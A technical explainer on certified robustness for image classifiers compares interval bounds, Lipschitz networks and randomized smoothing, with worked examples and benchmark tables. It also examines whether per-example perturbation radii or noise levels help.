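| Wrong | 15.0% |
| Correct, below 36/255 | 11.8% |
| Correct, 36/255 to 72/255 | 14.4% |
| Correct, 72/255 to 108/255 | 15.5% |
| Correct, 108/255 or more | 43.3% |

The figure "73.2% at 36/255" combines the last three rows, so it doesn't distinguish an image whose radius barely reaches 36/255 from one whose radius is three times as large.

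The choice of radius can also reverse a ranking. AOL, a 2022 network that Hu and colleagues include for comparison, is only 71.6% accurate, but its curve falls more slowly, to 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0% at the same three radii. The newer network is 9.2 points ahead of AOL at 36/255 but 5.7 points behind at 108/255.

### Average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius as well. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, compute it as the mean of C(x) over the test set, with zero for every misclassified image. This equals the area under the curve:

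$$\text{ACR}=\int_0^\infty c(r)\,dr.$$

Very different curves of certified accuracy against radius can have the same area. If one model certifies every image at exactly 0.5, and another certifies half of the images at 1.0 and gets the other half wrong, both have an average certified radius of 0.5. The first model's certified accuracy is 100% at a radius of 0.4 and 0% at 0.6, while the second's is 50% at both.

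AOL shows how this could matter in practice. If both curves continued in a straight line beyond 108/255, AOL's average certified radius would be about 0.48 and the newer network's about 0.36. This is only an extrapolation, but AOL would then rank first by average radius despite misclassifying nearly twice as many images.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) object to all such aggregates in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, because an attacker may care about one particular input, and the radius at that input can shrink while the average rises.

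### Interval bounds through one layer

Interval bound propagation starts from the ℓ∞ ball around an input, where every coordinate has an interval of half-width ε, and computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b and its inputs have interval centres μ and half-widths r. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the centres and half-widths of its outputs as

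$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The half-widths add up because each input may move in whichever direction is worst. For ReLU, which never decreases, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval.

At the input (0.6, 0.4), two neurons compute x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 = 0.1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.0. If each coordinate can change by up to ε = 0.1, each neuron's value can change by up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The intervals are [−0.1, 0.3] and [0.8, 1.2], which become [0, 0.3] and [0.8, 1.2] after ReLU. Suppose the two outputs are a₁ and a₂, and the current label leads its only rival by a₂ − 2a₁ − 0.3. The lead is 0.5 at the input, but the intervals allow a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.8 together, which would make it −0.1. The intervals therefore don't prove that the label stays the same within ε.

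The label is in fact stable. In this ball, a₁ reaches 0.3 only at (0.7, 0.3), where a₂ is 1.0 and the lead is 0.1. The interval method cannot prove this because it treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. At radius ε, it guarantees a lead of 0.5 − 6ε, while the true minimum is 0.5 − 4ε. It can therefore certify radii only up to about 0.083, although the true radius is 0.125.

In a deep network, the intervals widen at every layer and soon become useless. Certified training deals with this by including the intervals in the loss. It computes the lowest leads the intervals allow and adjusts the weights to make these positive for as many training images as possible. This minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. Melis and colleagues note that replacing the intervals with tighter bounds usually gives worse results, which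 earlier work attributes to the loss being harder to optimise.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let F(x) be the vector of a network's scores, suppose it is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2, and let the margin M(x) be the lead of the predicted label over its closest rival. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. Each of them then changes by at most L‖δ‖₂/√2, and the lead by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The label can't change while this is smaller than M(x), so

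$$R_2(x)\ \ge\ \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 for "frog" and 1.6 for "truck", the certified radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.283, just enough for the image to count as certified at 72/255. If the score for "frog" were 2.2, the radius would be 0.424, and the image would also count as certified at 108/255. Computing the radius takes only one ordinary run of the network.

A large margin does not prove a large radius if L is unknown. In their tutorial on Lipschitz networks, Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but its label changes at a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

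A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In ordinary networks this product is usually enormous. Hu and colleagues keep every weight matrix orthogonal throughout training, so each linear layer preserves lengths and the product stays at 1. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, leave the weights free but train with a loss that penalises steepness. They computed a bound of 15.8 for their CIFAR-10 network and showed that the true constant is at least 11.0, so the looseness of the bound shrinks the certified radii by at most about 30%.

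Underestimating L makes the certificates wrong. The power method, a common algorithm for computing a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes every radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in Leino and colleagues' reference implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

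### Counting votes under noise

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. If that label has a probability p above one half,

$$R_2(x)\ \ge\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ.

The formula is easiest to understand for a base classifier whose boundary is a plane at distance d from x. Only the noise perpendicular to the plane matters, so a noisy copy of x stays on the same side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), which gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p). A plane is the worst case, because with any other boundary and the same p, the majority label stays the same for at least this distance. Brau and colleagues express the same result as a Lipschitz bound, in which Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for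 any base classifier.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "frog". The true probability p of "frog" under noise is unknown, so the method uses a lower confidence limit for p. At 99.9% confidence the limit is about 0.89, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23 ≈ 0.61. With 6,000 votes for "frog", the radius would be only about 0.11. With all 10,000, the limit would be 0.9993 and the radius 1.60.

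With 10,000 copies, no certified radius can therefore exceed 3.2σ. A larger σ raises this ceiling but makes the images harder to recognise. To reduce this problem, Hedayatnia and colleagues use a diffusion model to reconstruct clean images from the noisy ones before classifying them. They also train the classifier on the diffusion model's worst errors. On ImageNet, their classifier with σ = 0.5 has an ordinary accuracy of 79% and a certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. Radii of 2.0 or more are above the ceiling for this σ. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy is 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0, but ordinary accuracy drops to 68%. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could be off by almost ten points.

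The shape of Φ⁻¹ adds to the problems with the average certified radius. At σ = 1, raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76 to the radius, as much as raising it from 50% to 78%. The average counts both improvements equally, although an image at 99% already has a large radius and an image at 50% has none. The average also depends on the number of noisy copies, which sets a ceiling on the radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues report an average of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1, not far below the ceiling of 3.2. With 100,000 copies the ceiling would be 3.8, so the average could rise without any change to the model.

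Different formulas can also suit different inputs. Cullen and colleagues compared the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), with a bound based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The usual formula gives the larger radius when the two leading labels receive nearly all the votes, but the Rényi bound can be much larger when other labels receive many votes. They recommend computing several certificates for each input and keeping the best.

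Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing both give each input its own radius, even if smoothing uses the same noise level σ for every input. A fixed ε is needed only afterwards, to count how many of these radii reach it. A verifier using interval bounds checks whether it can prove robustness at an ε chosen in advance, so finding an input's certified radius requires a search over ε.

### One radius wherever the model answers

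Leino and colleagues designed a model for which a single radius holds everywhere. They call a model ε-globally robust if no two points within ε of each other get different labels, but they let the model abstain. Without abstention, only a constant classifier could meet this condition.

Let y_i be the score of label i, K_i a bound on how fast that score can change, and j the predicted label. The model computes one extra score,

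$$y_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\big\{\,y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\big\},$$

and abstains unless y_j is higher. A change of size ε can lower y_j by at most K_jε and raise a rival's score by at most K_iε. If y_j exceeds the extra score, no rival can catch up within that distance, so every label the model returns has a certified radius of at least ε.

Using ε/2 in the formula is enough for global robustness at ε. Suppose two points at most ε apart both get an answer. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so the underlying classifier must give the midpoint the same label as each point. The two points therefore have the same label.

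This design uses a fixed radius, and the share of inputs that get an answer depends on that radius. Hu and colleagues' 256-million-parameter network would withhold correct labels for 11.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images if it abstained below a certified radius of 36/255, and for 41.7% if it abstained below 108/255. The answers it still gave could be wrong, and an attacker could alter an input to make the model abstain, as with Counter-Attack.

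K_i must cover the steepest part of the whole input space, even if the network is much flatter near real images. Leino and colleagues prove that this need not limit which inputs can be certified. For any finite set of inputs that a classifier can certify using the steepness near each one, another classifier makes the same predictions on them and certifies them all with a single global constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

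### Lost accuracy and unproved robustness

Certified accuracy can be low because the model is robust but no one can prove it, or because training for provability made the model worse. Melis and colleagues measured both effects in a seven-layer convolutional network. They trained a "teacher" adversarially, then trained a "student" with the same architecture to give each perturbed image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. They used AutoAttack for the attacks and a complete verifier for the proofs. All radii are in ℓ∞.

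| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the unproved part of the robustness. For the students, this is 3.3, 0.9 and 3.0 points, and some of those images may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. For the teachers, nearly all the robustness is unproved, but the evidence for "about 0" is thin. The verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

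The other loss is the difference between teacher and student. The student's ordinary accuracy is 9.5, 19.9 and 6.7 points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under attack is 4.0, 5.3 and 2.0 points lower. Networks trained this way therefore lose mostly ordinary accuracy, and little of their robustness remains unproved. There is almost no loss on MNIST, where at ε = 0.3 the student's certified accuracy (93.98%) is slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack (93.83%).

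The weight of the interval term controls the balance between the two losses. When Melis and colleagues reduced it on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply while accuracy under attack kept rising.

Certified accuracy alone can therefore rank the less robust of two models higher. CC-DIST, another recent method that trains a student from a robust teacher, uses the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. With the same teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had 69.97% accuracy under attack and 59.80% certified accuracy, while the method of Melis and colleagues had 68.38% and 65.20%. CC-DIST is probably at least as hard to fool, but about 10 points of its accuracy under attack are unproved, compared with about 3 for the other method.

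The differences are much larger between the best models of each kind. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, for the Lipschitz network SortNet, which has an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. The best model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% without one. Part of the gap arises because the leading adversarially trained models use far more data and computation. According to Brau and colleagues, one that reaches 74% was trained on 300 million generated images.

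### Current results in ℓ2

The next table combines results for Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks and Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. The CIFAR-10 Lipschitz network has 512 million parameters and used generated images in training. The ImageNet Lipschitz networks have two billion parameters, with a separate network for each radius.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Method | Accuracy | Certified |
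|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, 1 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |

These results don't include accuracy under attack, so we can't tell robustness that exists but wasn't proved from accuracy that was lost. CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison. The best ℓ2 model on RobustBench keeps 84.97% accuracy under attacks of size 0.5. The Lipschitz network's certified accuracy is 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42), so it is at most 55.8% at 0.5. That is at least 29 points below the RobustBench model, and smoothing is about 22 points below it.

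On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead at radius 1. But it runs a diffusion model and a classifier 10,100 times per image, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The Lipschitz network runs once, and its guarantee is deterministic, barring rounding errors. Both certificates also cover only small changes. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows all of them to change by only about 0.66/255 each. RobustBench tests ImageNet models with changes of up to 4/255 per coordinate.

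Lipschitz networks may still have room to improve. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that networks with L = 1 and a suitable architecture can approximate any function with L = 1. The proofs so far cover only functions with a single output, but they suggest that the constraint itself may not lower accuracy. Training data seem to matter a great deal. When the CIFAR-10 network was trained without generated images, making it larger raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues also report that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

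### What has changed since 2023

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) compared adversarial training with four certified training methods, including interval bounds. It tested all the models with AutoAttack, so the results measure robustness to attack, whether or not it was proved. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method's error was up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training's on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On TinyImageNet, the differences were up to 35 and 20 points. The best certified method was more robust than adversarial training only on MNIST in ℓ∞.

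De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the gap widens as ε grows. In experiments on synthetic data, it also widened when the classes were closer together. They trace both effects to unstable neurons, which can be on or off within the ball, like the first neuron in the interval example. The bounds are loosest for these neurons.

At the same ℓ∞ radii, the student models of Melis and colleagues are now only 9.5 percentage points less accurate than their teachers on clean CIFAR-10 images and 4.0 points less accurate under attack. On TinyImageNet, the differences are 6.7 and 2.0 points. The architectures and the adversarially trained baselines differ between the two studies, so not all of the improvement comes from better certified training. The main change in method is that recent losses combine adversarial examples with interval bounds, while older ones used only the bounds.

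With the same type of network, the method of Melis and colleagues improves certified accuracy over plain interval training mainly at small radii. It raises certified accuracy from 55.99% to 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 19.82% to 28.19% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the usual radius in tests of adversarial training, it raises ordinary accuracy by five points but certified accuracy only from 35.28% to 35.84%.

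## Does it help to set a different radius for each example?

Adversarial training with a separate ε for each image usually raises accuracy on unperturbed images, but it hardly changes how many images the model classifies correctly under attacks of 8/255. In randomized smoothing, choosing the noise level for each input gives larger radii, but the usual proof no longer covers them.

### When one ε can't suit every example

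If two examples with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them overlap, and no classifier can assign the correct label everywhere in both balls.

Suppose every image is a single pixel, with a bird at 0.50 and a deer at 0.54. At ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, the bird's ball reaches up to 0.531 and the deer's reaches down to 0.509, so any label a classifier gives to 0.52 is wrong for one of them. Only an ε below 0.02 works for both. A second bird at 0.10 is 0.44 from the deer, so it could have a radius of almost 0.42 if the deer's radius is 0.02, but a single ε would still keep its radius below 0.02.

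Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that CIFAR-10 has this problem at 8/255. Their example is an image of a bird with images of deer within that distance, but those deer images are not in the training set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images in the data and found no such conflict. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images from different classes.

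| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, balls with a radius of up to 27/255, more than three times the usual radius, would fit without overlapping.

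Yang and colleagues also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is correct throughout the ball of radius r around every input. An input from the class "frog" is at distance 0 from that class and at least 2r from any other. A change smaller than r alters each distance by less than r, so "frog" stays nearest. A class here includes every picture of its kind that could ever occur, so nobody has the full set needed to compute these distances.

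### Estimating the largest feasible radius

Half the distance between classes may be too large a radius, because an image can be close to a mixture of other images without being close to any one of them. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones therefore take each image's nearest neighbours from another class and find the weighted average of them that is closest to the image. The smallest distance between any image in the dataset and its weighted average is R\*, their estimate of the largest feasible ℓ2 radius.

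| Dataset | Half the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes | R\* |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

On CIFAR-10, R\* is only slightly above the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can exceed R\* in ℓ2 norm by changing 340 of the 3,072 coordinates.

R\* is a weaker limit than the overlap of two balls, though. Most of the averages look like blurred versions of the original image with no clear object in them. Kienitz and colleagues count any label there as noise, but one could equally say that the original label still applies. Close averages are also rare, with only 132 of CIFAR-10's 450,000 combinations of a training image and another class having an average closer than 1.375. When the team added a larger set of such averages to the training data under the original labels, test accuracy fell,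 but accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 52% to 60%.

Class separation is also a poor guide to the best training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the ε with the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the value suggested by the separation, while on two-dimensional data it was about twice the suggested value. Part of the reason may be that a robust classifier can exist but be hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example in which many straight lines separate two classes perfectly but only one achieves the largest possible radius. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that separated classes can also be scattered, so that an image lies closer to another class than to the rest of its own.

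So at the usual radii, the benchmark images don't rule out a single ε. The better argument for varying ε is that networks are much harder to make robust on some images than on others.

### Adjusting ε after each attack

Balaji and colleagues keep a separate radius ε_i for each training image and adjust it according to whether an attack succeeds:

1. For the first few passes through the data (usually ten on CIFAR), train with the same ε for every image. An untrained network guesses at random, which would otherwise make every ε_i shrink.
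2. Attack each image with PGD at ε_i + γ, where γ is a small step. If the label stays correct, propose ε_i + γ.
3. If the label changes, attack again at ε_i. Propose ε_i if the label now stays correct, and ε_i − γ if it doesn't.
4. Move ε_i a fraction β of the way to the proposal and save it for the next pass.
5. Train on a PGD example of size ε_i if the network classifies the clean image correctly, and on the clean image otherwise.

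With made-up settings of γ = 2/255 and β = 0.1, an image's radius rises from 8/255 to 8.2/255 if the model still classifies it correctly under an attack of radius 10/255.

The next table compares this method with training at a fixed 8/255. The attack is PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | Right but unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fixed | 83.20% | 42.36% | 40.84% |
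| | Adaptive | 87.26% | 41.16% | 46.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Fixed | 86.85% | 44.84% | 42.01% |
| | Adaptive | 91.34% | 46.54% | 44.80% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fixed | 55.11% | 19.91% | 35.20% |
| | Adaptive | 63.90% | 17.11% | 46.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Fixed | 59.58% | 25.49% | 34.09% |
| | Adaptive | 68.80% | 24.36% | 44.44% |

Accuracy without an attack rises by 4 to 9 points, but accuracy under attack changes by less than 3 points and falls in three of the four cases. So an attack of size 8/255 can change most of the additional correct answers, and the assumption of a fixed radius of 8/255 fails more often than before.

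A smaller fixed ε would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained fixed-ε networks at every multiple of 1/255 up to 8/255. The adaptive networks had a better combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than any of these, so the method does more than lower the average ε. But the tests used only PGD, and a stronger attack could change the comparison. The adaptive CIFAR-10 WideResNet was also more vulnerable to attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network, with 58.20% accuracy compared with 62.77% for the fixed-ε version.

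On ImageNet, the loss at large radii is clearer. The fixed ε was 16/255, and each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, which made it easier to withstand than one that could aim for any wrong label. The adaptive ResNet-50 was more accurate than the fixed-radius one without an attack (62.71% vs. 50.99%) and at 8/255 (54.63% vs. 49.11%), but much less accurate at 16/255 (22.72% vs. 35.82%).

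The values of ε_i are informative. Many images with a small ε_i are ambiguous to people too, and most images with a large one have an obvious label. But the method assigns these radii only to training images, so finding the radius of a new image still requires a search.

### Training at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, try to increase each training image's distance to the boundary directly, up to a cap d_max. The method, max-margin adversarial training, repeats these steps:

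1. Separate the images in the batch that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD at the size saved from the previous pass. Then bisect along the direction PGD found, to locate the point where the label changes.
3. Save the distance to that point for the next pass.
4. If the distance is below d_max, add the boundary point to the batch with the image's true label.
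5. Update the network on the clean images and the boundary points together. For correct images, the clean loss has a weight of one third and the boundary loss two thirds.

At the boundary point, the true label and another label have equal scores. Lowering the loss there gives the true label the higher score, so the boundary has to move outward, at least in that direction. Training at a fixed ε doesn't guarantee this for an image whose radius is smaller than ε. Suppose the radius is 0.10, ε is 0.30, and the other label scores 2 points higher than the true label at distance 0.30. An update could cut that gap to 1.5 points while moving the boundary in to 0.08, so the training loss would fall even though the radius shrank. Ding and colleagues prove that fixed-ε training maximises a lower bound on the radius if ε is below the radius, but only an upper bound if ε is above it.

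Their experiments fit this account. CIFAR-10 networks trained with a fixed ε of 24/255 reached about 11% accuracy, close to random guessing. When the team raised ε gradually from 0 to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the training data, accuracy reached 58%.

Of 500 training images tracked in ℓ2, 37.8% had an attack distance below 0.05 after fixed training at ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. The difference is large, but a more typical fixed ε might have left fewer images so close to the boundary. An ε of 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 limit and well above 1.375, the radius at which balls around the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes begin to overlap.

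In ℓ∞, with CIFAR-10 and combined PGD attacks, the gains are at large attack sizes:

| Training | Accuracy | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 12/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% |
| Fixed, 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% |
| Max-margin, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% |

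The max-margin network is slightly less accurate on clean images than the network trained at a fixed 8/255, and three points worse at 4/255, but almost seven points better at 16/255. Max-margin training mainly enlarges the radii of images that already had fairly large ones. It is practical because its cap needs little tuning, whereas a poorly chosen fixed ε can ruin a network.

TRADES uses the same ε for every image but splits the loss into one term for accuracy and another for stability. It beats the max-margin network at every attack size up to 12/255, so a better loss helped more here than a separate radius for each image. Ding and colleagues suggest combining the TRADES loss with separate radii, which seems sensible.

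### Finding the certified radius during training

Both of these methods rely on attacks, so the distances they use may be too large. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) uses interval bounds instead. For each input, these bounds guarantee the true label a lead that shrinks as ε grows, and the certified radius is the ε at which that lead reaches zero. In the two-neuron example, the certified radius was about 0.083.

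Their method, ACERT, works as follows:

1. Compute the interval bounds at ε = 0 and at a cap, ε_max. If the bounds give a rival the lead at 0, the radius is 0. If the true label still has a guaranteed lead at the cap, the radius is ε_max.
2. Otherwise, find the root with Brent's method, a standard numerical algorithm that needs two to four iterations here.
3. Compute the loss on the worst scores that the bounds allow at that radius.
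4. Add the ordinary loss on the clean image with a weight κ, and update the network.

Reducing the worst-case loss at the root increases the certified radius, for the same reason that reducing the loss at the decision boundary increases the margin in max-margin training. Each training step takes about 3.3 times as long as a step of fixed-ε interval training.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with ε_max = 8.8/255. The average certified radius is a percentage of ε_max. The last column is this average divided by the accuracy, which gives the average over correctly classified images only.

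| Method | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Average if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε, no clean loss | 48.94% | 41.23% | 84.2% |
| Fixed ε, tuned κ | 62.84% | 40.70% | 64.8% |
| ACERT, no clean loss | 62.21% | 41.80% | 67.2% |
| ACERT, tuned κ | 64.63% | 41.20% | 63.7% |

Without the clean loss, ACERT is 13 points more accurate than fixed-ε training, but adding the clean loss to fixed-ε training gives most of the same gain. With κ tuned for both methods, ACERT is ahead by 1.8 points of accuracy and half a point of average radius. Its average radius on correctly classified images is slightly smaller, so the gain in average radius comes entirely from classifying more images correctly. On TinyImageNet, at a cap of 1/255 and with κ again tuned for both, ACERT raises accuracy from 30.67% to 32.66% and average radius from 19.90% to 21.38%. On MNIST, at a cap of 0.4, both measures rise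 by less than a point.

Nurlanov and colleagues also report that ACERT doubles the average radius at a fixed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, from 9% to 18% of the cap, or from about 0.8/255 to 1.6/255. They rank methods by a new score, the square root of accuracy times average radius, which rises from 50.49 to 51.58 in the tuned comparison. This gain is small, but it isn't an artifact of the new score, since accuracy and average radius both improve.

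### Choosing the noise for each input

Randomized smoothing has its own fixed setting, the noise level σ. Suppose a base classifier has a flat boundary at distance 1.2 from an image. Sampling 100,000 noisy copies limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. When σ = 0.5, the limit is about 1.9 and the certified radius is about 1.18. An image near the boundary may need the smaller σ.

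Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level σ for each image by gradient ascent on the certified radius. They start from a common σ, then repeatedly estimate the radius from noisy copies of the image and adjust σ to increase the radius. They write the noise as σ times a standard normal vector, which makes the gradient with respect to σ easy to estimate. The value of σ fell from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and rose from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. The same procedure can set σ during training.

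The paper's abstract reports that certified accuracy at radius 0.5 improves on the strongest baseline by 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, but the paper's tables don't support these figures. The strongest baseline at that radius is SmoothAdv, which trains smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples. Compared with SmoothAdv, certified accuracy rises from 46.7% to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 (6.1 points) and from 54.6% to 58.8% on ImageNet (4.2 points). The 9-point figure matches the gain over MACER, a weaker baseline at this radius.

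These gains come almost entirely from larger radii. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy with SmoothAdv hardly changes (76.0% and 76.2%), and 5.4 points of the 6.1-point gain require no retraining. At radius 2.0, where no fixed σ in the comparison certified any image, the adaptive version certifies 4.3%. Whether the larger radii are valid is a separate question.

### Why the usual proof fails

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) applies only when the votes at x and x + δ are taken under the same noise. If σ depends on the input, the two points use different noise, so the formula doesn't guarantee the prediction at x + δ.

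A one-dimensional example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the base classifier returns "frog" between −1 and 1 and "truck" elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, "frog" gets 95.4% of the votes, which gives a supposed radius of 0.84. If the rule for choosing σ gives 2 at x = 0.1, the noise there is so wide that "truck" gets 62% of the votes. The label therefore changes at a distance of 0.1, far inside the supposedly certified ball. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier methods that vary the noise.

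Alfarra and colleagues recognise the problem and repair it with a memory. The system stores every input it has labelled, with the label and the certified ball, and compares each new input with this list:

- If the new input lies inside an old ball with a different label, the system returns the old label and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the old one.
- If the new input lies outside that ball but the two balls overlap, the system keeps the new label and shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.

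By construction, no two stored balls with different labels overlap, but the labels now depend on the order of the inputs. In the one-dimensional example, if 0 arrives before 0.1, both get the label "frog". If 0.1 arrives first, it gets "truck" with a radius of 0.60, and 0 then gets "truck" as well. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) add in *AdaptDel* that errors may propagate from one output to later ones and that the memory requires storage and computation.

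The order matters even more if there is an attacker, because the memory protects an image only after the system has received it, and an attacker normally submits only the altered image. A certified accuracy measured by submitting clean test images first doesn't cover that case.

Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping balls with different labels in their experiments, so the memory changed none of their results. This is weak evidence that the radii are valid, because test images are probably too far apart to reveal a conflict that an attacker could find right next to one of them. Kienitz and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 2.75 apart in ℓ2, and most of the certified radii are below half of that.

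### How fast σ may vary

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out what can be proved when σ changes from point to point. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x, σ₁ a lower one at a neighbouring point, p the share of votes for the leading label at x, and N the number of coordinates. If

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}<\sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{N}}},$$

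the votes at x can't certify the neighbouring point, however close it is. For CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, the right-hand side is 0.951, and a tighter version of the theorem gives 0.953. For MNIST the tighter limit is 0.908 and for ImageNet 0.994. A drop in σ of less than 1% can therefore be enough to rule out a certificate on ImageNet.

The reason is that high-dimensional noise has an almost constant length. With 3,072 coordinates and σ = 0.5, the noise vector is about 27.7 long, give or take 0.35. If σ is 5% lower, the length is about 26.3. A worst-case base classifier could tell the two noise levels apart by length alone and return "frog" for one and "truck" for the other. A certificate makes no assumptions about the network, so it has to allow for such a classifier.

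A valid certificate is still possible if σ varies slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues require that

$$|\ln\sigma(x_0)-\ln\sigma(x_1)|\le r\,\|x_0-x_1\|_2$$

for a small constant r. At distance a from x, the noise level then lies between σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra). It is enough to check these two extremes at each distance and report the largest distance at which both pass. With r = 0.01, one of the values they tested, σ can change by at most about 1% over a distance of 1.

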